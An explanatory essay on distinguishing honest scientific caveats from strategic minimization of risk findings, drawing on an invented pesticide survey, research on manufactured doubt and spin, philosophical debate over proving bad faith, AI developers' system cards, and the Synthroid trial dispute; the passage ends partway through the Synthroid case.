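# How to tell honest scientific caveats from strategic minimization

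## What honest caveats and strategic minimization are

Tobacco, chemical and drug companies have long studied the hazards of their own products, and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now do the same. When they publish their findings, they add caveats, which are stated limits on how far a reader can trust a result or extend it to other cases. Caveats are an ordinary part of scientific writing because almost every study has weaknesses, but they can also be used to make a bad result look harmless. Strategic minimization means presenting a risk finding as weaker or less important than its authors believe it to be, in order to protect an interest. A reader who has only the published text often cannot tell it from ordinary scientific caution.

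In an invented case, a company that makes a garden pesticide surveys 400 people who spray it and 400 who do not. Twenty-four of the sprayers (6 per cent) have a persistent hand tremor, compared with twelve of the others (3 per cent). The company's scientists think the pesticide is probably the cause.

In one version of their report, they write that tremor was twice as common among the sprayers. They add that the true ratio could be anywhere from just above 1 to almost 4 because there were so few cases, and that it falls to 1.8 after adjusting for the sprayers' somewhat older age. In the other version, they write that 94 per cent of sprayers had no tremor, that the survey relied on self-reports from a single region, that a survey cannot establish causation, and that more research is needed before anyone draws conclusions. Both versions rest on the same 36 cases, and neither contains a false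 sentence. Readers of the first learn that there is probably a problem and how unsure the scientists are of its size, but readers of the second will think there is little to worry about, which the scientists do not believe.

The definition depends on that last point. If the scientists sincerely believed the tremors were a fluke, the second version would be poor reporting but not strategic minimization.

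Manufactured doubt, one of two older, related terms, is uncertainty about a harm that someone produces or exaggerates on purpose, usually to delay regulation or liability. In *Environmental epidemiology in a crossfire*, Etzel, Grandjean and Ozonoff (2021) say they use the word "manufacture" to stress that special interests do this with recognizable techniques. Manufactured doubt typically targets a whole body of evidence, much of it other people's work, whereas strategic minimization concerns how an organisation presents a finding it accepts.

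A related term in medical research is spin. Chiu, Grundy and Bero (2017) reviewed 35 reports on it in *‘Spin’ in published biomedical literature*. The field's most influential definition covers reporting strategies, "whatever their motive", that make a treatment look beneficial when the trial's main result was not statistically significant. Spin therefore includes honest mistakes, unlike strategic minimization. It also tends to make a treatment look good by leaving caveats out. In the trials with non-significant results that Chiu and colleagues could pool, 30 per cent of abstracts (141 of 474) had a high level of spin in their conclusions, such as expressing no uncertainty or failing to acknowledge the non-significant result. An author who wants a hazard to look small, by contrast, writes too many caveats, so counting them helps only if one also knows what the author stood to gain.

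### Three tests of an honest caveat

An honest caveat is true and proportionate to its effect on the conclusion, and its author would have made it whatever the result.

Truth is the easiest of these to satisfy. It rules out invented limitations, but the minimized pesticide report passes without trouble.

Proportion is harder to check. One way is to ask how bad a flaw would have to be to change the answer. The survey relied on people's own reports of tremor, which are an imperfect measure, but it did so in both groups. To erase the difference, half of the sprayers' reported tremors would have to be imaginary while every tremor reported by the others was real. Accounting for the age gap lowers the ratio from 2 to 1.8, and the honest version gives that figure. The minimized version lists self-reporting and the single region as limitations without estimating their effect on the result, so readers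 may assume the effect is large.

Etzel and colleagues describe a recurring disproportion of this kind in real disputes. In 1965 the British epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill listed nine features that help in judging whether an association is causal. He offered them as viewpoints, useful where they applied. Critics of unwelcome studies have often treated them as requirements, so that one missing feature seems to defeat the causal claim, although none is necessary except perhaps that the cause comes before the effect.

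The remaining requirement is symmetry, which can be checked with a swap test: would the authors have written the same caveat if the same study had come out the other way? Suppose tremor had been equally common in both groups. A company that would then have announced "no evidence of harm", without mentioning self-reporting or the single region, does not really regard those features as serious limits. *Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) describes two psychology experiments on a similar idea. Inducing people to think about possibilities contrary to their beliefs corrected biased judgment better than telling them to be as fair and unbiased as possible.

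The swap test needs care because some genuine limits apply in only one direction. If testers may have failed to draw out everything a machine can do, that casts doubt on a finding that it is harmless but barely weakens a finding that it is dangerous. Nobody outside the company can see what caveats a study would have included if the result had been the opposite, so outsiders have to compare the caveats across several of the company's studies instead.

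### Misleading with true sentences

As in the pesticide example, a writer can deceive without stating anything false. Philosophers call trying to deceive with a truthful statement "paltering." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives an example in which John asks his girlfriend Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week. She answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks. That is true, but she also had a date with him the night before. Mary has paltered, but on the traditional definition she has not lied, because she believes what she said.

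American securities law makes a related distinction between half-truths, which are accurate as far as they go but omit critical qualifying information, and pure omissions, in which the speaker says nothing. The U.S. Supreme Court explained the distinction in *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024), where the anti-fraud rule at issue covers half-truths but not pure omissions. The minimized pesticide report is a half-truth in these terms, whereas publishing nothing about the survey would have been a pure omission.

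*How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) uses a computer model of the tobacco industry's methods to study how much an organisation can achieve only by selecting which results to share. Simulated scientists choose between action A, which works half of the time, and action B, which works slightly more often, though the scientists do not know that at the start. Each scientist tests the action that looks better so far, sees colleagues' results, and revises a degree of belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. Simulated policy makers start out sceptical of B, run no tests, and learn from some of the scientists. A propagandist looks through all the scientists' results and passes on to the policy makers only those that happen to favour A. Because B's advantage is small, chance regularly produces such results.

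Nobody in the model fabricates data or does bad science. Yet under many settings the scientists became more than 99 per cent confident in B while the policy makers became almost certain of A. Policy makers who listened to more scientists were harder to mislead. The simulated policy makers are more trusting than a real regulator would be, since they take the forwarded results at face value and count some of them twice, so the model is poor evidence about how often the method works in practice. It does show that checking every sentence for accuracy is not enough, because any deception lies in what is selected and emphasized.

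### Motivated reasoning and plain error

An honest author can write a lopsided report. A person engaged in motivated reasoning examines unwelcome evidence more closely than welcome evidence, without intending to mislead anyone. *The Selective Allure of Neuroscientific Explanations* describes motivated reasoning as an unconscious tendency that leaves people convinced they are objective.

MacCoun (1998), in *Biases in the Interpretation and Use of Research Results*, describes a 1977 experiment in which the psychologist Michael Mahoney sent experts in behaviour modification one of five versions of a manuscript, all with the same methods but with different results. The experts rated the methods more highly when the results supported their own views. The manuscript also contained an accidental mistake, which experts who disliked the results were significantly more likely to notice. Two years later,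 Lord and others gave 24 supporters and 24 opponents of the death penalty two fictitious studies of deterrence, one favourable and one not, and swapped the research designs between the studies for half of the participants. Participants found fault with whichever design produced the answer they disliked.

The reviewers who caught Mahoney's typographical mistake were right, and presumably sincere. A caveat can therefore be accurate and sincere but still fail the swap test, because its author would never have looked for the flaw if the result had pleased them.

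Plain error is easier to separate from minimization, at least in the long run. Soskolne, Kramer and colleagues (2021) note in *Toolkit for detecting misused epidemiological methods* that people misuse science intentionally, through error or from bias, which they define in the usual way as a systematic, not random, departure from the truth. An author who only makes mistakes should sometimes overstate the company's problem and sometimes understate it, so twenty errors that all favour the company are hard to attribute to carelessness. But motivated reasoning would produce the same one-sided pattern, and the published reports alone will rarely show whether the authors were deceiving the public or themselves. Settling that requires evidence of what they believed, though people disagree about whether outsiders must prove bad faith at all.

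Scientists' funding is a poor guide to what they believe. MacCoun was surprised by surveys in which most scientists with tobacco-industry funding acknowledged that smoking is addictive and causes lung cancer. He concludes that people should be slow to attribute bias, but adds that the finding does not excuse these scientists' professional conduct. The finding also suggests that an industry can keep disputing a harm in public while many of the researchers it pays accept that the harm is real.

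### What is unwelcome to an AI developer

AI developers report their risk findings mainly in system cards, documents that describe the tests, risks and safeguards of a model they release. Some of the tests help show whether the model has reached a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the developer's own safety policy calls for stronger safeguards. Such abilities might include helping someone build a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks.

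Many caveats in these documents should be genuine. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls the science of evaluating advanced AI systems "nascent", because their capabilities are broad, change quickly and depend on context, and people often discover unexpected ones only after release. A system card that expressed no uncertainty would be more worrying than one that expressed a lot.

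It is harder to tell what a developer stands to lose from a finding than it was for the pesticide company. A result is unwelcome if accepting it would leave the reporting organisation worse off in the decision at hand. Evidence of a dangerous capability is plainly unwelcome when a regulator is deciding or the developer is applying its own policy, because it can lead to expensive safeguards or a delayed release. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, an OpenAI spokesperson acknowledged that new safety requirements could slow the company's releases, and an Anthropic spokesperson said that Anthropic might hold back "even when it costs us". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a more general reason to expect understatement: many harms from AI fall on third parties, and companies have less incentive to spend money on preventing harms that are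 diffuse, delayed or hard to trace.

The same evidence can help a company with investors and customers, because a system that is dangerous in the wrong hands is evidently powerful. In September 2026, the Associated Press article *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* examined what the two companies might gain by warning about their own models. Experts and former government evaluators told the agency that the companies appeared to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own oversight, at a time when they needed fresh capital. Anthropic replied that it had called for regulation for several years, and OpenAI pointed out that it had recently paused training of its most advanced models. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic ramp up AI warnings as competition heats up* quotes Gary Marcus, an academic critic of the industry, who told reporters that the companies' talk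 of a slowdown looked like "pre-IPO marketing" (an IPO is a company's first sale of shares to the public). In the same article, David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's top AI adviser, accuses Anthropic of spreading fear to obtain rules that would sideline its competitors.

These are accusations about motive, and a warning can serve the company that gives it and still be correct. A Straits Times column, *AI's doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing*, makes one of the strongest cases that AI companies overstate the danger. The columnist notes that OpenAI held back GPT-2 in 2019 as too dangerous and later released it without any disaster, but concedes that Anthropic's evidence on its Mythos model, which found previously unknown security flaws in several operating systems, is unsettling. Marcus himself said in 2023, in CNN's *Forget about the AI apocalypse. The real dangers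 are already here*, that motives seemed mixed and that some executives were probably "genuinely worried".

The law can also change what a company gains by disclosing a risk. Tom's Hardware, in *Frontier AI employees alarmed*, reports that Anthropic listed existential risks to humanity among the risk factors in its share prospectus. A cautious lawyer would want that warning included even if it might look like boasting about power, because the American statute on share offerings, as the Supreme Court noted in the Macquarie case, creates liability for omitting a required material fact from a registration statement.

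Whether an AI finding is unwelcome therefore depends on the decision it informs, such as whether a regulator will permit a release or whether a fund will buy shares. A caveat that plays down a hacking capability deserves suspicion when the regulator is deciding, but when the fund is deciding, the concern is a missing caveat. One system card may reach both audiences, so it is important to choose which decision to consider before reading the caveats. A critic who chooses afterwards can make any sentence look self-serving, by calling a strong warning marketing and a weak one a cover-up.

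### From 28 tactics to four signs

The fullest attempt to catalogue how organisations play down harms comes from public health. In *The science of spin*, Goldberg and Vandenberg (2021) compared five cases from their earlier review, *Distract, delay, disrupt* (2019). The cases were the tobacco industry; the coal industry and black lung disease; the sugar industry and heart disease; Syngenta, the maker of the weedkiller atrazine; and the Marshall Institute, a think tank that disputed climate science. The researchers began with tobacco, recording and defining each deceptive tactic they found in industry documents, scholarly work and journalism. They then repeated the search for the other four cases, widening the definitions where practices differed slightly, and ended up with a list of 28 tactics.

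All five organisations or industries used five of them:

- attacking the design of unfavourable studies
- recruiting reputable people to defend the favoured position
- misrepresenting data
- using hyperbolic or absolutist language
- gaining influence over government and laws

Goldberg and Vandenberg regard these five tactics as the strongest indication that doubt is manufactured. This inference is weaker than it sounds, because they selected cases already well documented as deception and had no comparison group of honest organisations. Honest organisations may also use tactics that every offender uses. Universities, for example, recruit eminent supporters, and health campaigners exaggerate. Goldberg and Vandenberg partly accept this point, warning that some tactics have legitimate uses and that one tactic alone does not necessarily indicate deception.

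The list is more useful as a guide to where to look. Recruiting allies, using strong language and lobbying are ways to win an argument, and they reveal little about whether a particular caveat is honest. The tactics that do help answer that question leave signs in the reporting itself. A sign is an observable feature that is more common under strategic minimization than under honest reporting. It is evidence but not proof, and its weight depends on how many times more common it is (the likelihood ratio).

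There are four such signs. The first is **caveats attached only to unwelcome results**. It corresponds to attacking study design, which Goldberg and Vandenberg define as emphasizing flaws that have only minimal effects on the outcome. The second is **internal statements that differ from public ones**. None of the 28 tactics matches it exactly, but documents that came out through litigation were essential to building the five cases, and such documents can show what an organisation knew while it was saying something else. The third is **analysis choices changed after the results are known**. It overlaps with misrepresenting data, which includes cherry-picking, and with trying to dictate how others measure an exposure or outcome, a tactic used in every case except the Marshall Institute's. The fourth is **late or missing publication**, the visible result of suppressing incriminating information,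 which also occurred in the same four cases.

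## Whether outsiders must prove bad faith

Strategic minimization depends by definition on what a report's authors believe, which outsiders can rarely observe. A critic who accuses a company of it therefore seems to need some proof of bad faith. Philosophers of science have argued for more than a decade about whether critics do need such proof. They mostly discuss dissent, meaning objections to widely accepted scientific claims, and a company that adds caveats to its own findings is not exactly dissenting. But in both cases, people need to tell doubt that helps them find the truth from doubt that gets in the way, usually without knowing why anyone raised it.

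### Why motives seem to matter

In *On the Harms of Agnotological Practices and How to Address Them*, de Melo-Martín (2023) rejects the view that bad faith is what makes doubt illegitimate and that critics should establish it before they dismiss anyone's doubts. She grants that the view is intuitive, and notes that people usually define disinformation by intention as well. The view seems to follow from the role that motives play in research. Research adds to knowledge largely because researchers want, at least in part, to find out what is true. Someone who wants only to confuse the public or protect profits has no such reason to choose fair methods or read the data fairly. The people behind the best-documented campaigns of doubt, such as the tobacco industry's, had aims like these.

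The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, offered $10,000 to scientists who produced results contradicting a report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Biddle and Leuschner (2015), in *Climate skepticism and the manufacture of doubt*, ask what exactly is wrong with this offer. Wanting a particular result does not by itself make it wrong, because scientists working within an established theory usually expect particular results too, and suspect their own experiment first when they do not get them. Having political or economic aims is not enough either. The philosopher Philip Kitcher has argued that a community of scientists who want fame or money as well as truth can do better than a community of pure truth-seekers, because ambition spreads them over more lines of research.

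Biddle and Leuschner find it plausible that dissent damages science when it comes from people who care only about the political or financial outcome. They call this the "depraved motivations account", but they look for a different one. Some climate sceptics sincerely believe what they say, so a test for insincerity would miss them. It is also extremely difficult to show that any given scientist is motivated solely, or even mainly, by something other than the truth.

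### Problems with proving a motive

In *The Fight Against Doubt* (2018), de Melo-Martín and Intemann argue that the commonly proposed criteria for identifying inappropriate dissent are all flawed. De Melo-Martín restates their case against the bad-faith criterion in her 2023 paper. She says any criterion should be reliable and should work early enough to prevent harm.

Bad faith is hard to prove because motives are hidden, and people with bad ones have reason to conceal them. Some writers suggest inferring it from things outsiders can see, such as a financial conflict of interest, a habit of addressing the public instead of other scientists, or criticism without an alternative theory. De Melo-Martín replies that each of these can have an innocent explanation. Scientists with financial interests can still be trying to find the truth. Groups that scientists do not recognise as experts may have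 to go to the public to get a hearing, and a critic can be right that a method is weak without having a better theory.

It is also unclear whose motives count. Many people may contribute to a study, and others decide how to use the results. At the pesticide company, a statistician might have listed the single region because it is a real limitation, and a manager might have kept the sentence because it was convenient. If a lawyer also cut the comparison with people who do not spray, no one person's intention would explain the document.

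Another objection would hold even if outsiders could know people's motives. In the 1960s and 1970s the sugar industry sponsored research that presented fat and cholesterol as the main causes of heart disease, which drew attention away from sugar. De Melo-Martín considers the findings on fat arguably sound, although she notes that other scholars have challenged this history. A reader who rejected the studies because of the sponsor's motives would have rejected sound results. The programme did its damage by helping to hold back research on sugar.

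Finally, the evidence about motives in the tobacco, oil and drug industries became public many years after the research, when much of the harm had already happened. This seems to be a decisive objection to relying on proof of bad faith to prevent harm, since people need an answer before such evidence comes out.

The objection has less force against other uses of such evidence. Late proof can still help victims obtain redress, and it gives people a reason to check the same company's next report. De Melo-Martín accepts both points and says that tobacco companies' research deserves rigorous scrutiny because of the companies' history.

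### Inductive risk and broken standards

Biddle and Leuschner look at features of the research that others can examine, instead of motive. They begin from inductive risk, the risk of harm from wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. The philosopher Richard Rudner pointed out in 1953 that no evidence makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one must judge that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Accepting that a drug has no serious side effects should require more evidence than accepting that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

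Wrongly concluding that a chemical is harmful hurts its makers most, while wrongly concluding that it is safe hurts the people exposed to it most. Biddle and Leuschner call these producer risks and public risks. Every study design trades one against the other to some extent, so a company accused of bias can reply that it has merely weighed the two differently from its critics.

To answer that reply, Biddle and Leuschner borrow an example from the philosopher Torsten Wilholt. Ninety per cent of government-funded studies of low doses of bisphenol A, an industrial chemical, found an association with harm, while none of the industry-funded studies did. Some of the industry studies used a strain of rat that is particularly insensitive to oestrogen, although the chemical's toxicity has to do with its similarity to oestrogen. Using that strain made the studies much more likely to miss a hazard,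 though less likely to raise a false alarm. Wilholt calls the choice biased because it broke a convention, spelled out by an expert group in toxicology, that researchers should use animals that respond to the type of substance under test. An outsider can detect the breach from the description of the methods, without knowing why the researchers chose that strain.

Biddle and Leuschner conclude that dissent from a hypothesis is detrimental to knowledge if all of the following are true:

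1. Wrongly rejecting the hypothesis is likely to have severe consequences outside science.
2. The dissenting research violates established conventional standards.
3. The research guards against producer risks by letting public risks grow.
4. The people who would pay for one kind of mistake are mostly not those who would pay for the other.

In *When is Scientific Dissent Epistemically Inappropriate?*, Miller (2021) applies the conditions to the tobacco industry's long denial that smoking causes lung cancer. Wrongly rejecting the link meant illness and death for smokers and the people around them. The industry's research relied on dubious standards and put profits ahead of public health, and the public bore most of the harm. A critic in the 1950s could therefore, in principle, have condemned this research without seeing any internal memos, but would have had to show which standards each study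 broke. Miller covers that step in one short sentence.

Such dissent harms knowledge as well as health. Biddle and Leuschner contrast it with a shoddy attack on Einstein's claim that simultaneity is relative, which physicists could ignore because no powerful group stands to gain from it. Climate scientists, however, have had to answer the same poor objections repeatedly, sometimes before Congress, and a few have admitted to softening their claims for fear of attack. In *On Epistemically Detrimental Dissent* (2016), Le Bihan and Amadi trace the harm to just two causes, skewed research and effective publicity, and argue that outside agendas and severe consequences only contribute in some circumstances.

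When an organisation reports on its own product, two of Biddle and Leuschner's conditions do little to separate honest from dishonest authors. The pesticide company's customers would suffer the tremors, and the company would lose the sales, whichever version of the report its scientists wrote. A critic therefore has to show that the report breaks research standards and favours the producer. Showing a broken standard is difficult because the minimized version uses the same survey as the honest one. The critic would have to argue that leaving out the comparison with people who do not spray violates a standard of reporting. That is easy to argue in epidemiology, but harder in a field with few settled standards, such as advanced AI testing.

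### Counterexamples and Miller's revision

De Melo-Martín and Intemann object that Biddle and Leuschner's conditions about producers miss some clear cases of harmful dissent. People who deny that HIV causes AIDS, or who doubt the safety of childhood vaccines, are not protecting the makers of a hazardous product. If anything, they threaten the profits of the drug companies that sell the treatments and vaccines. Miller points out that this does not strictly refute Biddle and Leuschner, who claim only that their conditions are jointly sufficient, so dissent can be harmful without meeting them. But he thinks that missing such clear cases makes their account much less useful. The problem matters less when a company assesses its own product, because the company both produces the hazard and writes the report.

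Their objection about standards is more troublesome. Scientists often disagree about whether someone has broken a rule. One group sees noise it can discard where another sees a signal. Miller answers with Wilholt's view that shared standards are conventions about how much error a research community will accept. These conventions let scientists judge the reliability of a stranger's results from the procedure alone.

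But Miller also worries that a convention may itself be unfair. Researchers commonly call a result statistically significant only if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme less than 5 per cent of the time. When the question is whether a substance is harmful, this convention treats it as safe until someone proves otherwise. Suppose that 23 of the pesticide sprayers had reported tremor instead of 24. A standard test would then give a probability of about 6 per cent, and the company could follow the convention and still announce that it had found no significant difference. Miller suggests that people might sometimes legitimately accept a threshold of 7 per cent, or presume a substance unsafe until its makers show that it is safe.

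He therefore proposes three replacement conditions, any one of which makes dissent inappropriate:

- a politically illegitimate process produced the dissent or turned it into a basis for public action
- accepting the dissent would distribute inductive risks unjustly
- the dissenters use evidential thresholds outside a workable range, or thresholds that they know are likely to rule out certain results

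He thinks a threshold of 4.6 or 6 per cent would be workable but one of 45 per cent would not, because it would let through results barely better than chance. As an example of a threshold that rules out an unwanted result, he describes a researcher who stopped recording ladybird deaths on day seven, after an earlier trial in which nearly all had died by day eight. The word "know" makes the account depend on a state of mind again, though one that is easier to establish than motive. The earlier trial is good evidence of what the researcher knew, whatever the researcher hoped to achieve.

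Miller does not define a legitimate process, beyond suggesting that it should limit massive lobbying and adequately represent the people affected, and he leaves the question of just distribution to ethicists and ordinary politics. He answers the objection that an unfair view might be true by arguing that value judgments are so entangled with scientific claims that if the judgments are flawed, the claims are too. This goes too far for someone reading a risk report. Whether the pesticide causes tremor does not depend on who would suffer from a mistake. An unjust distribution of risk is a reason to demand better evidence of safety, but it does not make a finding of safety false.

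The two sides may also disagree about the risks themselves. Some HIV deniers claim that the treatments cause the symptoms of AIDS, so they would call treatment the unfair risk. Miller's solution is to accept the view more likely to rest on knowledge. He looks for a consensus among diverse researchers who mean the same things by their terms and draw on several kinds of evidence. That works well for HIV, but a company studying a new product may hold most of the evidence, and there may be no independent consensus.

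In *Navigating Dissent by Managing Value Judgments*, Elliott thinks that criteria like Miller's can identify egregious cases but that people will disagree about whether harder cases meet them. His example of a hard case is bisphenol A, which Biddle and Leuschner also use to illustrate bias. The two uses are compatible, because a critic can show that one study used unsuitable rats even if it is still unclear whether everyday doses are harmful. For hard cases, Elliott recommends disclosing and managing the value judgments behind the dispute instead of first deciding whether the dissent is legitimate.

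### Grounds for scrutiny and grounds for a verdict

Critics and defenders of these criteria come closest to agreeing when they consider what a criterion is for. De Melo-Martín allows that bad faith, or another unreliable criterion, may be good enough for choosing which research to examine more closely. If the suspicion is mistaken, scientists have spent some time checking sound work, which is part of their job anyway.

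She sets a higher standard for ignoring research, since scientists who ignore a sound objection lose what they could have learned from it. Forbidding or defunding research also requires a reliable criterion, and mistakes in doing so would probably do the most harm to marginalised groups who challenge common assumptions. She thinks neither measure would work very well, because wealthy sponsors can keep publicising research that scientists ignore and can pay for research that public bodies will not fund.

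In a 2018 paper defending the account she developed with Biddle, Leuschner agrees that it is reasonable to worry about wrongly disqualifying dissent, but maintains that someone still has to reveal manufactured dissent to protect scientific and public discussion. Nash's *In defense of “targeting” some dissent about science* (2018) also favours responding to some dissent, with attention to context. Miller concedes that targeting even clearly inappropriate dissent may not always be wise.

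They still disagree about how much scrutiny helps. De Melo-Martín points out that criticism gives bad research more publicity, and that years of well-founded criticism have not ended public confusion about climate change. She would put more effort into making scientific institutions trustworthy and into debating values openly, because people can accept the science and still oppose a policy. These are good reasons not to count on scrutiny to clear up public confusion, but they matter less when a regulator must decide how far to rely on a single safety report.

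Scrutiny can also be more burdensome than de Melo-Martín suggests. In 2005 the congressman Joe Barton wrote to Michael Mann and other climate scientists about a well-known graph of past temperatures. He demanded that Mann disclose his funding sources, the locations of his data, his computer code and a detailed history of his research. A critic might reasonably ask a chemical company for much the same things. Biddle and Leuschner treat the letters as intimidation, and Mann later wrote that answering them took a lot of time and required legal advice. The U.S. National Academy of Sciences examined the same work through a panel of experts and peer review. It had high confidence in the temperature record for the past 400 years and less confidence in earlier periods. This matched the uncertainties Mann and his colleagues had already acknowledged. A weak sign can justify an inquiry like the Academy's,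 but not open-ended demands on the researchers.

### Whether the label silences fair criticism

Anyone can misuse these ideas. Schachtman Law's *Manufacturing Consent*, a blog post by a lawyer who has defended manufacturers in product-liability suits, accuses the public-health writer David Michaels and others of a double standard. The lawyer complains that when scientists with industry ties criticise a study, people call the criticism corrupt, but when such scientists accept that a hazard is real, people call it a reluctant admission. He adds that accusing someone of manufacturing doubt assumes the conclusion in dispute, and that science depends on doubt.

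A defence lawyer has a professional interest in this argument because the job includes challenging studies of harm. That is a reason to check the argument, and some of it holds up. Critics fail the swap test if they dismiss an objection because of who made it but would have welcomed it from an ally. However, they can fairly give a company's admission more weight than its denial, as long as they still read the denial. A company has little reason to invent a hazard that will cost it money, so its admission is usually better evidence, except where the warning also brings it some benefit.

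Academic philosophers share part of the worry. De Melo-Martín and Intemann argue in *Who's Afraid of Dissent?* (2014) that treating dissent as an obstacle to public policy is "both misguided and dangerous". Elliott reports that some scholars now use the term "manufactured consensus" for claims of scientific agreement made while reasonable opponents remain. He mentions commentators who think journalists settled too early on a consensus about the origins of COVID-19. He suspects the journalists were reacting in part to earlier criticism for giving climate sceptics too much room.

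### Reliability and blame

De Melo-Martín says in a note that intentions matter when people judge moral culpability. This suggests that whether outsiders must prove bad faith depends on what they are deciding. A farmer deciding whether to keep using the pesticide needs to know that tremor was twice as common among sprayers, and how uncertain that figure is. It makes no difference to the farmer's health whether the scientists who obscured the figure were lying, fooling themselves or careless. If the signs suggest that a report understates a risk, the farmer should rely on it less in all three cases. A court deciding whether the company committed fraud, however, needs evidence of what people at the company believed.

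The methodological defects that these accounts describe are useful for answering the farmer's question. Biddle and Leuschner look for broken standards, Le Bihan and Amadi for skewed research, and Miller for unworkable thresholds. Carrier's *Fake Research* (2023) describes research with severe methodological defects that favour an outside interest, typically in obstructing regulation. These philosophers disagree about what else matters, but a defect that favours one answer makes that answer less trustworthy, whatever anyone intended.

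Outsiders do not need to prove bad faith before they examine a report more closely or discount its conclusions. Evidence of motive can still help, because proof of bad faith is a good reason to distrust the parts of a report that nobody can check.

Critics should claim only what their evidence supports. Someone who has only seen lopsided caveats can say that a report probably understates a risk. Accusing the company of strategic minimization takes more evidence, because it is a claim about what the company's scientists believe. The milder criticism is also easier for an honest company to answer. It can publish the missing comparison or repeat the study with a more sensitive strain of rat, but it would struggle to prove that its scientists were sincere.

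## Caveats attached only to unwelcome results

An organisation shows this sign when it attaches a caveat to results it dislikes but omits it from results it likes, even though the caveat applies to both. Outsiders can check for this without knowing anyone's motives, because the evidence is in the published text. They need at least two results to compare, since a long list of limitations on a single result may only mean that its author is careful.

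Outsiders can approximate the swap test by finding two of a company's studies that use similar methods, one with a welcome result and one with an unwelcome result. For each caveat on the unwelcome result, they ask whether it would weaken the welcome result as much, then check whether the company mentioned it in that study too.

Suppose the pesticide company had also asked its 800 people about skin rashes and found no more among the sprayers than among the others. That result would also rest on self-reports from a single region. Self-reports might even be a bigger problem for it, because a real difference is harder to detect when people overlook or forget rashes. If the company listed both limitations in its report on tremor but neither in its report on rashes, that would be a sign of strategic minimization.

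### The Synthroid trial

The manufacturer of Synthroid helped to plan a trial of the drug, then turned against the trial when the results came in. Synthroid is a brand of levothyroxine, a synthetic hormone for people whose thyroid gland makes too little. It dominated a market worth $600 million a year, helped by the manufacturer's claim that rival preparations were not bioequivalent, meaning that they did not deliver the same amount of hormone to the blood at the same rate. *Thyroid Storm* (Rennie, 1997), an editorial in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* (JAMA), reconstructs the dispute from letters, memos and the contract. Rennie was not neutral, since he worked at the university that ran the trial and was a deputy editor of JAMA, which had lost an accepted paper because of the dispute.

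In 1987 Flint Laboratories, which then made Synthroid, approached Betty Dong, a pharmacist at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). She was a promising choice for the company because she had recently published a letter naming Synthroid as one of two preferred preparations. Flint and Dong signed a long contract that fixed the trial's design and data analysis, and both expected Synthroid to prove superior. The company gave her $250,000, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Drug Firm Suppressed Test Data for Years, Doctors Say*. Its representatives visited about three times a year to check the work, helped sort out small problems and gave no hint of larger ones.

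Twenty-two women with underactive thyroids took Synthroid and three competing preparations in random order, each for at least six weeks. The main investigators, including the statisticians, did not know which preparation each woman was taking. At the end of 1990 Dong sent the results to Boots Pharmaceuticals, which had taken over Flint. Her team had found all four preparations bioequivalent and calculated that substituting the cheaper ones could save $356 million a year.

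Boots spent the next four years trying to discredit the trial. It cited scores of deficiencies in patient selection, laboratory measurements, statistics and much else. It faulted Dong's team for omitting procedures that the protocol had never required, and it criticised statistical methods it had agreed to. It also alleged many ethical breaches, but did not respond when the university asked for details it could investigate.

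Boots complained to the chancellor, all the vice-chancellors and several department heads. Two university investigations found only minor, easily corrected problems. UCSF concluded that Dong's team had done rigorous work and complied with the contract, and that Boots had known about the small deviations when they happened. Leslie Benet, who chaired a UCSF department, described the company's dealings with Dong in a memo as "harassment" meant to prevent publication.

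JAMA accepted the paper in November 1994. Dong withdrew it twelve days before it was due to appear, because the contract gave Boots a veto over publication and the university would not defend her team if the company sued. The following July, Gilbert Mayor, who had monitored the trial for Boots, and two colleagues published the trial's data in a journal where he was an associate editor. They did not acknowledge the people who had done the work. Their article included a table of 18 "major study limitations". Dong's paper appeared in April 1997, after a delay that Rennie puts at about seven years.

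Carter Eckert, the president of the company, by then called Knoll, defended what it had done: "I stopped a flawed study that would have put millions of patients at risk." Knoll put its scientific case to the U.S. Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in December 1996. The FDA's *Synthroid Meeting Minutes* (1997) list its objections:

- nobody had established before the trial that the tablets contained equivalent amounts of the drug, and the assay used to check them was flawed
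- Dong's team lacked an adequate basis for judging patients' thyroid status, and 17 patients had no record of two hormone tests that the protocol required before they enrolled
- the researchers had not controlled for meals
- tablet counts showed that patients had not taken the drugs as instructed
- the researchers had not properly assessed patients' reports of symptoms

Some of this may have been right. The missing hormone tests, if Knoll described them correctly, were a departure from the agreed protocol. Mayor and his colleagues also made a serious technical point. They accepted that the four preparations were bioequivalent on the uncorrected figures, but said they no longer were after correcting for baseline hormone levels. Hormone already in the blood can hide a difference between tablets. If a patient already has 60 units, and one tablet adds 40 and another adds 30, the totals of 100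 and 90 differ by only 10%, although the second tablet delivers 25% less. Dong's team thought the correction inappropriate, partly because it produced negative amounts of hormone.

Rennie himself attached a caveat to the trial. Average levels of thyrotropin, which doctors use to monitor treatment over the long term, were similar on all four preparations, but individual patients' levels differed. Some doctors might therefore hesitate to switch a patient who was already doing well. Readers can tell from this caveat, but not from a table of 18 limitations, which decision the weakness affects and which it doesn't.

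The company's conduct fails the swap test mainly because of its timing. Its representatives had access to all the records and could have asked about meals, tablet counts and enrolment tests on any visit, when the researchers might still have fixed the problems. Rennie finds it hard to believe that the company would have tried so hard to block the trial if Synthroid had won.

### How the company treated its own study

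Readers do not have to rely on that guess, because the company also had a study with a welcome result. In 1992 two Boots researchers, Berg and Mayor, reported that Synthroid and Levoxine, one of the rivals in Dong's trial, differed in absorption. The company used the article to support its claim that Synthroid was superior.

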